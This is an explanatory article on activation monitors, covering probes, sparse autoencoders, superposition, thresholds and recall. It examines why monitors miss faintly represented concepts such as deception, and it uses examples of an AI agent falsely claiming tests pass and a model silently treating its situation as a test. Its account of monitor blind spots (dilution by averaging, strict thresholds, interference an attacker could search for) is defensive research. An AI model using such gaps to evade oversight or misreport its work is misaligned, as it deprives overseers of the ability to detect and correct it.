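# Weakly present concepts and missed detections in activation-based monitoring

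## What activation monitors read, and what "weakly present" means

Activation monitoring supervises a language model by reading the numbers it computes internally, not only the text it produces. A monitor turns those numbers into a score for some property, such as deception or harmful intent, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers already run such monitors on commercial systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind monitors that Google DeepMind put into its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. One worry is that a property may register only faintly among everything else the model is processing, so that its score never reaches the threshold.

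### Why look inside at all

AI agents are mostly supervised from the outside, by a second model that reads their actions and the reasoning they write while planning them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, describes this as typical practice. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical account of the same tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make monitoring successful are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes,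 without any written working; the earlier models that AISI tested reached about 6 minutes. When a model solves a problem this way, it leaves no written reasoning for a monitor to read.

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic expect the same trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale, and names actions and activations as other places to look. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the growth of unwritten reasoning as a reason for Anthropic to work quickly on monitors that inspect activations. There is some evidence that activations contain information the text leaves out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues,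 2026) describes an audit in which translating the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into English revealed cases where the model treated its situation as a test and never mentioned it. Still, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

### Activations and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In a large model, this vector is a list of thousands of numbers. It reflects both the token and whatever the model has drawn from the text before it, but a person can't interpret it by reading the raw numbers.

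To get anything out of it, most monitors rely on the idea that concepts correspond to directions in the space of possible activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, write the idea as a sum:

$$h(x) \approx \rho_1(x)\,w_1 + \rho_2(x)\,w_2 + \dots + \rho_d(x)\,w_d$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, each $w_j$ is the direction of one concept (such as "is written in French"), and $\rho_j(x)$ is the amount of that concept in the input. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. It is an approximation, and nobody has shown that it covers every concept a model uses. Activation strength is how far the activation extends along a concept's direction.

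A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other. If a model represents more than $m$ concepts, some of their directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout along one concept's direction also picks up part of any overlapping concept that is active on the same token. Suppose two directions are 120 degrees apart, so that each unit of the second concept subtracts half a unit from the readout of the first. If the first concept has strength 1 and the second has strength 4, the readout for the first is 1 − 2 = −1, which is lower than the 0 it would be if neither concept were present. Overlaps between pairs can be much smaller than this in a layer with thousands of dimensions, but many concepts may be active at once, and their interference can add up.

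A concept is weakly present when it contributes little to the activation, or to the score for the whole text, compared with interference and noise. A strength of 1 is easily enough for detection on a token with little interference, but far too little on a token where many other concepts are active.

### One token through a probe

Suppose a coding agent reports "all tests pass" without having run any tests, and follow the token "pass".

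The most common monitor is a probe, a small classifier that developers train on activations without changing the language model. A linear probe consists of a direction, which is a list of numbers with as many entries as the activation. The probe computes the dot product of the two lists by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. In three dimensions, for example, an activation of (2, 1, 0.5) and a probe direction of (0.5, −1, 2) give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Practical versions rescale this result slightly. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes on sabotage and on deception that models do not put into words, divides the dot product by the typical length of activations at that layer and adds an offset learned in training.

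One can find the direction by fitting a logistic regression to labelled examples or, more simply, by subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses subtraction to separate correct from incorrect attempts at a problem.

That covers a single token, but an alarm usually concerns a whole text, so the monitor has to combine the token scores, a step called pooling. In the basic design that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe scores every token's activation at one layer from the middle of the model and averages the scores. Suppose the scores are 0.1 for "all", 0.3 for "tests", 1.0 for "pass" and −0.2 for the full stop. The average is 0.3, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 raises no alarm, although the score for "pass" alone is above the threshold. If the average had been above it, the operator could have applied a safeguard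 instead of letting the model continue.

### The same token through a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on unlabelled activations, with no concepts specified in advance, to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People then work out what the dictionary entries, called latents, seem to represent.

The encoder first computes a score for every latent from the activation for "pass", again using a dot product and an offset. A selection rule then sets most of those scores to zero, for instance by keeping only the largest few. The latents whose scores are kept are the active ones. The SAE multiplies each active latent's direction by its score and adds the results to approximate the original activation. For example, the scores might be 6.1 for a latent about software testing, 4.0 for status reports, 3.2 for plain English prose and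 0.9 for claims without evidence. If the rule keeps the largest three, the score for claims without evidence becomes exactly zero.

This matters for faint concepts because an operator can still use a probe's low score, either by lowering the alarm threshold or by adding the score to other low scores. The SAE outputs zero, just as it would for a text about gardening, so no later adjustment to the alarm can recover the 0.9.

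### Measuring what a monitor misses

Four measures recur throughout the research. Recall is the share of true cases that the monitor flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, so random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random harmless one. It does not depend on the threshold, and it is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.

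The invented scores below belong to ten harmless texts and five deceptive ones.

| Case | Harmless scores | Deceptive scores | Threshold | Recall | FPR | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 20 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 25 | 9.5 | 100% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Stricter threshold | the same | the same | 22 | 20% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Every score 4 lower | −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 16 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 21 | 9.5 | 20% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.92 |

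The deceptive text scores higher in 46 of the 50 possible pairs of one deceptive and one harmless text, so the AUROC is 0.92. It is the same in every row because the ranking never changes. Recall drops from five of the five deceptive texts to one, either because the operator raised the threshold to avoid the one false alarm or because all the scores fell while the threshold stayed the same.

Operators have reason to set a strict threshold, because a service with a million harmless requests a day would produce 100,000 false alarms at an FPR of 10%, and 10,000 even at 1%. They usually score a set of harmless texts and place the threshold so that only 1% or 5% of them exceed it. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) did this for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. A linear probe on Llama-2, a small,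 older open model from Meta, had an average AUROC of 0.950 across twelve families of jailbreak, but its average recall was 0.705 at the 5% target and 0.363 at the 1% target. No internal detector tested on any of the four models averaged a recall above 0.416 at the 1% target.

Tehabsim and colleagues also report that one detector on Llama-2 caught 11.4% of one attack family at an actual FPR of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%, because the attacks had scored just under the stricter threshold. They call this an operating-point failure and distinguish it from a ranking failure, where attacks do not reliably outscore harmless prompts. The linear probe on Llama-3 had a ranking failure on the same family, with an AUROC of only 0.586. Lowering the threshold catches attacks that score just under it, with modestly more false alarms, but when the ranking is bad it does little except flag more prompts of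 both kinds.

Scores also shift in practice, as they do in the table's last row. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe and its threshold fixed while updating the underlying language model. Across 18 such comparisons, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, but the FPR at least doubled in ten, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. In another, the FPR fell by at least half, making the monitor more permissive than intended.

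AUROC is still a reasonable measure. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it as the main one because the paper studies what activations encode about lies, though it acknowledges that a lie detector in real use needs a strict limit on false alarms. But a good AUROC is weak evidence about misses, while a poor one is more informative. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five deception probes reached AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.72 on unfamiliar data. At an FPR of 1%, they caught between 1.8% and 7.5% of the deceptive cases, compared with the 1% that random flagging would have caught.

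### Four situations behind one low score

A weakly present concept is one of four possible reasons a true case scores low, and each needs a different remedy.

The concept may have low strength at the token the monitor reads. Its direction is correct, but it contributes, for example, 0.3 where a clear case contributes 3, so ordinary interference is enough to hide it. A lower threshold or a readout that cancels some of the interference may help.

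A concept can also be weakly present when it has normal strength but appears on very few tokens. If five tokens in a text of a thousand score 3 and the rest score 0, averaging them gives a pooled score of 0.015. Kramár and colleagues encountered this dilution when harmful content made up a small part of a long prompt, and they changed how their probes combine tokens. The averaging hides the concept in this case, but it is still visible in the token-by-token scores. Low strength makes a concept weakly present in the activations, while dilution makes it weakly present only in the pooled score.

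A concept can also be present, even strongly, but unreadable by the chosen method. The simplest cause is a misaligned probe. If the probe's direction is 80 degrees from the concept's, it registers only about a sixth of the concept's strength, so a strength of 6 reads as about 1. In other cases, no linear readout is adequate. Shi and colleagues analyze a one-dimensional model in which one concept pushes the activation up and another pushes it down. The best linear readout recovers half of the variation in each concept, however rare the concepts are. A readout that handles positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% when each concept is active 1% of the time, and it errs only when both are active and cancel out. They therefore distinguish a concept that is represented, meaning that some decoder does better with the activation than without it, from one that is accessible to a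 particular kind of decoder. A low score from a linear probe is evidence about whether the concept is linearly accessible, but the concept may still be represented.

Finally, the model may not represent the concept at all. A model that repeats a falsehood because it was in the training data is wrong but not deceptive, so a deception probe should give it a low score. If the text was labelled a lie, the label is wrong. Improving the monitor can't help when the concept is absent, so supervision has to rely on the model's outputs and actions. Absent concepts are hard to distinguish from unreadable ones, because a concept may be present even if every decoder tried so far has failed to find it.

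Researchers disagree about which of these situations accounts for most real misses. One view is that a layer carries so many overlapping directions that interference can hide a weak concept, and a monitor will then miss it even when everything else works. Another is that any concept that guides behaviour must be strong at some token or layer. This fits the finding in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) that reliable evidence for a concept sits in a small number of its highest-scoring tokens. A third view is that in most misses the concept is clear in the activations, but the monitor misreads it because its probe points in the wrong direction or its threshold suits a different set of texts.

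## The view that interference hides weak concepts

On this view, the interference on a token can exceed what a weak concept contributes to the score, so a monitor will miss weak concepts even if its probe points exactly along the concept's direction and the operator set its threshold on texts like the ones it now monitors. The argument is mostly arithmetic, so its assumptions are easy to check.

### Signal, cross-talk and residual

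Shi and colleagues split a linear probe's readout into three parts. With the same symbols as before, plus $v$ for the probe's direction and $\xi$ for whatever part of the activation no concept accounts for, the readout for concept 1 is:

$$v \cdot h = \underbrace{(v \cdot w_1)\,\rho_1}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq 1} (v \cdot w_j)\,\rho_j}_{\text{cross-talk}} + \underbrace{v \cdot \xi}_{\text{residual}}$$

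If the probe points along the concept's direction $w_1$ and every direction has length 1, the signal is the concept's strength. Each other concept adds interference, also called cross-talk, equal to its own strength times the cosine of the angle between its direction and $w_1$. Vompa (2026) points out in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that making the whole activation larger doesn't help, because it multiplies signal and cross-talk by the same factor.

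Some overlap is unavoidable once concepts outnumber dimensions. The Welch bound, a result from 1974, gives the smallest value that the largest overlap can take when $d$ concepts share $m$ dimensions:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |w_i \cdot w_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

The proof uses the $d \times d$ matrix of overlaps. Each direction overlaps itself by 1, so the diagonal sums to $d$. The eigenvalues therefore also sum to $d$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. The squared entries have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when the $m$ eigenvalues are equal, which makes it $d^2/m$. Subtracting $d$ for the diagonal leaves at least $d(d-m)/m$ for the $d(d-1)$ entries off the diagonal. Their average square is then at least $(d-m)/(m(d-1))$, and the largest overlap is at least the square root of that average.

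For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1/2, the size of the overlap between directions 120 degrees apart. For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 1/64. An overlap that small is harmless by itself, but many concepts are active at once.

### A worked example

In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the overlap between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/64. Suppose 100 other concepts are active on a token, each at strength 1 and in a random direction. Their contributions are independent, so the variances add, and together the concepts produce cross-talk with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100}/64 = 10/64$, or about 0.156.

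Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, use a general form of this calculation. The variance of the cross-talk is the number of active concepts times their mean squared strength times the mean squared overlap. The mean squared overlap is close to $1/m$ when concepts far outnumber dimensions. They treat the cross-talk as normally distributed, and the resulting theory matched the losses of the small networks they trained.

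Ignoring the residual, a harmless token's score is cross-talk alone, so 1% of harmless tokens score above 0.36, which is 2.33 standard deviations. An operator who wants a 1% false positive rate sets the threshold at 0.36. A token on which the concept has strength 0.5 scores 0.5 plus cross-talk, and the monitor detects it if the sum exceeds the threshold.

| Strength of the concept | AUROC | Recall at 5% FPR (threshold 0.26) | Recall at 1% FPR (threshold 0.36) | Recall at 0.01% FPR (threshold 0.58) |
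|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 16% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 36% | 15% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 94% | 81% | 30% |
| 0.73 | 1.00 | 99.9% | 99% | 83% |

Recall rises steeply with strength. At a 1% FPR, the monitor misses most cases of a concept at strength 0.2 and almost none at 0.73. The AUROC column barely reflects this difference. At strength 0.5 the ranking is nearly perfect, but the monitor misses 70% of cases at the strictest threshold. In this model, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of exactly 50% at a 1% FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues' linear probe on Llama-2 had the same average AUROC but a somewhat lower recall of 36%.

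### Why rare misconduct calls for so few false alarms

An FPR as low as 0.01% can be reasonable when misconduct is rare. Suppose that ten in every million requests involve real misconduct, always at strength 0.5. At a 1% FPR, the monitor in the example detects eight of the ten but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so a reviewer has to open about 1,250 alarms for each true case. At 0.01%, there are only about 100 false alarms and about one alarm in 34 is real, but the monitor misses seven of the ten cases.

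If the monitor blocks requests automatically, its false alarms disrupt ordinary users. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that the AI company Reflection AI built to catch users and models engaged in cyberattacks. Alfano, Stein and colleagues note in the paper that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable, and they set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a challenging set of harmless transcripts.

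Monitoring agents requires an even lower FPR, because the monitor scores an agent repeatedly during one task. The Reflection AI probe scores every token and can flag a conversation at the first token above the threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) shows that the FPR of a single score doesn't measure how often a harmless task will set off an alarm. If a task had 100 independent steps, a 1% FPR per step would flag 63% of harmless tasks. To flag only 1% of harmless tasks, the operator would need an FPR of about 0.01% per step, which is the last column of the table. Steps within a task resemble each other, so the actual increase is smaller.

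### One strong neighbour

The cross-talk in the example is the sum of a hundred small contributions, some positive and some negative. A single large negative contribution can harm detection as much. Suppose a concept at strength 0.5 occurs on the same token as another concept at strength 2, and the cosine between their directions is −0.15. The stronger concept lowers the weaker one's score by 0.3, to 0.2, so recall at a 1% FPR falls from 81% to 15%.

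Training can produce an overlap this large, which is almost ten times the typical overlap of random directions in 4,096 dimensions and would practically never arise by chance. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress twelve concepts into fewer dimensions and then read them back. With six to ten dimensions available, the networks placed concepts in opposite pairs, so that each concept subtracts from the readout of its partner. This causes little error overall if the two rarely occur together, but a large error when they do.

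The neighbour must also be missing from most of the harmless texts that the operator used to set the threshold. If it were active in those texts too, their scores would fall by the same 0.3, so the operator would choose a lower threshold and recall would not change.

### How far the assumptions hold

The worked example assumes 100 active concepts, random directions, concepts that switch on independently, and an untuned probe that points along the concept's own direction.

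Nobody knows the true number of active concepts, but sparse autoencoders give a rough idea. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) lists average counts of 121 active latents for a dictionary of Llama-3.3-70B and 408 for one of Gemma-2-9B. These counts are weak evidence about the models because people who train dictionaries have a lot of control over them. But recall is sensitive to the number of active concepts. With 408 concepts at strength 1 in the same 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cross-talk doubles to 0.32, and recall for a concept at strength 0.5 drops from 81% to 23% at a 1% FPR.

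Assuming random directions, if anything, slightly overstates the monitor's performance. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, examined 40 sets of directions from released models and dictionaries, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders. For each set they calculated the mean squared cross-talk under the best possible linear readouts. Random directions came within 0.05% of the Welch minimum. All 40 released sets had more cross-talk than random sets of the same shape, from about 0.6% to 20% above the minimum. A 20% increase in mean squared cross-talk raises the standard deviation by about 10%, enough to lower the 81% to 72%. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model had cross-talk close to the minimum, so the excess seems to reflect what the real model had learned.

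### What a fitted probe can cancel

The assumption that the probe is untuned matters most, because developers normally fit their probes to examples. A fitted probe can tilt away from a neighbour that interferes with it. For the neighbour at cosine −0.15, tilting the probe until it is at right angles to the neighbour's direction, then rescaling it so that it still reads the target concept at full strength, removes the loss of 0.3 and increases the cross-talk from everything else by only about 1%.

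Linear discriminant analysis, which Tyagi and Heimersheim describe but did not test, does this for all neighbours at once. It sets the probe's direction to

$$v = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations with and without the concept, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ turns the probe away from directions along which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

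How much fitting a probe helps depends on how concentrated the interference is. Suppose that half the variance of the interference comes from a handful of common concepts. A probe that cancels them reduces the standard deviation of the interference from 0.156 to 0.110. At a 1% false positive rate, this raises recall from 81% to 99% at strength 0.5 and from 15% to 30% at strength 0.2. If the interference instead comes evenly from a very large number of concepts in random directions, activations vary equally in every direction and fitting makes no difference. Prieto and colleagues report that a small number of directions often captures most of the variation in real text data, which suggests that fitted probes can cancel a good deal of the interference.

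Borobia and colleagues prove that the Welch minimum still applies to any set of linear readouts, fitted or not, once each readout is scaled so that one unit of its own concept reads as 1. But that minimum is an average over all pairs of concepts, including pairs that rarely occur together, so a probe for a single concept can do better in practice by cancelling its overlap with common concepts and accepting more overlap with rare ones.

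According to a result in Shi and colleagues' survey, an optimised linear readout can reduce the total squared error by a factor of $d/m$, which would be 16 for 65,536 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, but this reduction doesn't help a monitor. In the evenly spread arrangement where the factor is exact, the optimised readout is the untuned one multiplied by $m/d$. It shrinks signal and cross-talk by the same factor, so recall is unchanged once the operator rescales the threshold.

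Fitting a probe requires examples of the interference, which harmless texts can provide in large numbers. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam emails using one to ten positive examples. Using 1,750 harmless emails instead of an equally small number raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by 9 percentage points, averaged across the five best probes. But when they tested the same probes on text messages, the extra harmless emails lowered recall by 3 points. A plausible reason is that a fitted probe cancels the interference found in its training data, and a different kind of text produces different interference.

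### Effective interference

The Welch bound counts every overlap, including those between concepts that never appear on the same token. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes account of how often and how strongly concepts appear together. They call it effective interference:

$$I_{ij} = c_{ij} \times \pi_{ij} \times M_{ij}$$

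Here $c_{ij}$ is the overlap between the two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the fraction of tokens on which both concepts are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths on those tokens. Two directions with a cosine of 0.6 have no effective interference if the concepts never occur together. If the cosine is 0.05 and the concepts occur together on half of all tokens with an average product of 4, the effective interference is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if the cosine is 0.5 and the concepts occur together on 1% of tokens with an average product of 20.

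The last two pairs have the same score but cause different problems for a monitor. The frequent, weak interaction is already present in the harmless texts the operator uses to set the threshold. The rare, strong one barely affects the threshold but changes a few scores by a large amount.

Costa and Tolooshams measured effective interference in sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, a small open model. During training, overlap across the dictionary rose while effective interference fell from its peak, which fits their prediction that training mainly separates directions that are active together. The remaining interference was substantial. In versions where the encoder and decoder learn separate directions, the interactions between latents, ignoring their signs, amounted to roughly 40–50% of the total squared length of the reconstruction. Latents that were often active together had overlapping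 decoder directions, but the encoder directions that detect them responded very little to each other's concepts, as a probe does when it is tilted away from a neighbouring concept's direction.

Some overlap helps detection. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to compress lists of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage, and "December" contributed to the readout of "Christmas". When both words occur, the overlap strengthens the signal, so a faint "Christmas" is easier to detect in a passage about December. The overlap also raises the "Christmas" score of December passages that don't mention Christmas. Costa and Tolooshams therefore warn that an interaction's sign, positive or negative, doesn't by itself show whether it helps or harms.

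Interference also helps less when a concept appears without the things that usually accompany it. Prieto and colleagues note that interference lines up less well with the signal when correlations in new data differ from those in training, and Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of a hard case. Misconduct by an AI agent could easily be a hard case for the same reason. An agent that lies about its test results does so during routine software engineering, without most of the things that accompany lying in ordinary text, such as quarrels and courtrooms.

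### How wide a layer would have to be

The calculations so far describe typical tokens. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studies the worst case, in which fixed linear readouts must recover every concept to within an error $\varepsilon$, whichever $k$ of the $d$ concepts are active and at any strengths between −1 and 1. The paper proves that a width of order $k^2 \log d$ is enough and that a width of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$ is necessary. Because the total number of concepts enters these bounds only through a logarithm, a layer can store very many concepts. Doubling the number active at once, however, requires nearly four times the width.

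The square comes from the possibility that all the overlaps shift a readout in the same direction. If no overlap exceeds $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active concepts can't shift a readout by more than $\varepsilon$, and random directions achieve overlaps that small at a width of order $k^2 \log d/\varepsilon^2$. For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that in a layer much narrower than this, some concept's probe must overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$ with at least $2k$ other concepts. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, and an input that activates exactly those $k$ concepts raises that probe's error above $\varepsilon$. Nearly the same lower bound holds when the monitor only has to give a yes-or-no answer, however its thresholds are chosen.

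In the worked example, 100 overlaps of 1/64 with the same sign would add up to 1.56, ten times the typical cross-talk of 0.156. With random directions the pushes mostly cancel, so typical cross-talk grows with the square root of $k$, and the necessary width grows roughly in proportion to $k$. Vompa proves that, without noise, a width of

$$m \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

keeps every readout's error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any set of $k$ concepts fixed in advance. With 100 active concepts out of a million, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 15,300 dimensions. The guarantee covers all million readouts at once, so a monitor for a single concept can manage with less. Decoders that work out all the active concepts jointly escape the $k^2$ requirement even in the worst case.

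The $k^2$ result is therefore weak evidence that monitors miss much in ordinary traffic. It is more worrying when someone, such as an attacker with many attempts, can search for the worst combination.

Weak concepts can be missed in the typical case as well as the worst case, because these guarantees require a minimum strength. In Vompa's analysis, a threshold that separates active from inactive concepts is guaranteed to exist only if the weakest active concept is stronger than the largest error on an inactive concept plus the largest error on an active one. If both errors can reach 0.3, a concept with a strength below 0.6 has no guarantee. Borobia and colleagues likewise note that, in the worst case, an activation containing a concept becomes indistinguishable from one without it as the concept's strength approaches zero, however the directions are arranged. In all 40 of the sets they examined,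 at least one concept could not be recovered by any linear rule in the worst case once enough concepts were active, and the number needed ranged from 13 to 45.

Crowding can even keep a concept out of the layer altogether. Guo and colleagues trained toy networks on 10,000 concepts, about 50 of them active at a time. In narrow networks, some concepts received a clear direction and the rest received almost none, which leaves a probe for them almost nothing to detect. When some concepts were more common than others, the rare ones tended to be those without a clear direction. However, every concept in these networks counted equally towards the training loss, which is unlikely to be true of a language model. In another toy model that Shi and colleagues review, a concept that matters enough to the loss gets its own dimension, where no other concept interferes with it.

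## The view that concepts which guide behaviour are strong somewhere

On this view, a concept that guides a model's behaviour will be strong on at least one token at some layer. A monitor that scores every token can therefore miss the concept on nearly all of them and still detect it from the highest score, because one clear token is enough to raise an alarm. Interference calculations would then be accurate for single tokens but would overestimate how often a monitor misses a concept in a whole text.

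In the same layer as before, with 4,096 dimensions and 100 other active concepts, a monitor that uses the highest token score in a 1,000-token text needs a threshold of 0.67, up from 0.36, to keep its false alarms at 1% of harmless texts. This assumes that cross-talk is independent from one token to the next. A concept with strength 1 on a single token, and absent from the other 999, passes that threshold 98% of the time, while averaging the scores would catch it only 2% of the time. If the monitor also searched 60 independent layers, the threshold would rise only to 0.80.

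The highest-score rule is reliable only when the peak is high. If the concept reaches only 0.5 on the one token where it is present, the rule detects it 15% of the time.

In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* gave an intuitive reason to expect a high peak: it may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception. A more mechanical reason is that a model's later layers must read a concept from the same crowded activations as the probe before they can act on it, so interference that hides the concept from the probe may well hide it from those layers too. However, a concept too weak for a monitor to detect might still have some effect, because later layers can combine faint evidence from many tokens and don't have to meet a 1% false positive rate.

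### How attention can sharpen a peak

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* describes how attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, could produce such peaks. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens in the text, takes a weighted average of information from them and adds the result to that token's activation.

Suppose a head is aligned with a concept. Tokens on which the concept is strong then give extra weight to other tokens on which it is strong, and the information the head adds points along the concept's own direction. One pass through the head changes token $i$'s score from $s_i$ to

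$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the concept influences those weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the head adds.

For example, suppose a text has ten tokens, of which eight score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, and suppose $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.5.

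| Score before | Weighted average of all ten scores | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.573 | 1.286 |
| 2 | 0.966 | 2.483 |

Every score rises, but the high ones rise most. The gap between the tokens that started at 0 and 1 grows by 14%, and the gap between those that started at 1 and 2 grows by 20%. In general, a gap $\Delta$ between two tokens becomes

$$\Delta' = (1 + \lambda\gamma V)\,\Delta$$

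where $V$ is the attention-weighted variance of the scores, averaged over the range between the two tokens. As long as the scores are not all equal, $V$ is positive and every gap grows.

The upper gap grows faster because $V$ is larger there. The token at 0 weights all ten tokens equally, which gives a variance of 0.41. The token at 2 gives much more weight to the two high scores, and the variance rises to 0.85. A second theorem in the paper states that gaps grow faster towards the top wherever the attention-weighted scores are positively skewed, meaning they have a long upper tail.

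Repeating the step many times evens out the high scores. Once scores are large, the high-scoring tokens put nearly all their attention on the highest one, so they all gain the same amount. With the same head, tokens at 10 and 20 both gain 10 and then 15, reaching 35 and 45. The gap is still 10, but the lower score has risen from 50% to 78% of the higher one. The paper attributes the peaks in real models to their having too few layers, and too much noise, for the scores to even out.

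### What the mechanism needs to start with

According to the theorem, a head amplifies existing differences, whatever caused them. Cross-talk also gives a harmless text high and low scores, and an aligned head spreads those out too. If the harmless scores follow a bell curve, their attention-weighted skew is zero, so all their gaps grow at about the same rate and no separate upper tail forms. A text containing the concept gains an advantage only if a few of its tokens already stand out. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't explain where this initial asymmetry comes from.

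The paper also proves that when other parts of the layer disturb the attention scores (the exponents in the formula for $\alpha_{ij}$), a gap grows reliably only if it is large enough relative to the disturbance. In the example, shifting each score by at most 0.1 can change a gap by up to 0.25, which is more than the 0.20 that the upper gap gained. This mechanism is therefore least certain to help faint concepts.

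The equation also lets every token attend to every other token, but in models that generate text, each token attends only to earlier ones. A strong token late in a text therefore can't strengthen one near the beginning.

Still, heads aligned with the concepts seem to exist. The researchers compared each head's alignment with a concept against its alignment with 5,000 random directions, and corrected for having searched many heads. Every concept had at least one aligned head in every model tested, with a median of six. They then removed heads one at a time, starting with the most aligned, and measured the gap between the top 5% of tokens and those in the middle of the distribution. In 80 of 83 concept-model pairs, this shrank the gap more than removing heads in random order did.

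### Evidence from images, essays and reviews

Most tokens that belong to a concept do not score unusually high for it. The researchers took images in which people had marked materials such as wood or glass, and compared the scores of tokens inside the marked regions with those of tokens from images without the material. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens inside the regions scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the material. The fractions were generally lower for text. Yet most images containing a material had at least one token above that percentile.

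The last finding is less impressive than it sounds because, by definition, 2% of tokens from images without the material are also above the 98th percentile. An image with 100 independent tokens and no wood would still have at least one token above that threshold 87% of the time. The true figure is lower because neighbouring parts of an image resemble each other, but a monitor would still need a much stricter threshold.

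A better test is whether the highest token score can tell which images and texts contain a concept. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are real:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

They used separate validation data to choose a layer and a threshold for each concept and method. The table shows results for linear probes on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a Meta model that processes images and text.

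| Dataset and its concepts | Average token score | Best alternative to the highest score | Highest token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO: objects in everyday photographs | 0.67 | 0.69 (asking the model) | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces: materials | 0.51 | 0.51 (average token score) | 0.57 |
| Pascal: objects and their parts | 0.71 | 0.71 (average token score) | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE: counterclaims and rebuttals in student essays | 0.51 | 0.55 (probe on the average activation) | 0.64 |
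| El Capitan: topics in software reviews | 0.52 | 0.58 (probe on the average activation) | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions: emotions in Reddit comments | 0.28 | 0.35 (probe on the average activation) | 0.45 |

Using the highest token score gave the best results on all six datasets. It also had the best average result in 47 of 48 combinations of other models and ways of finding concept directions.

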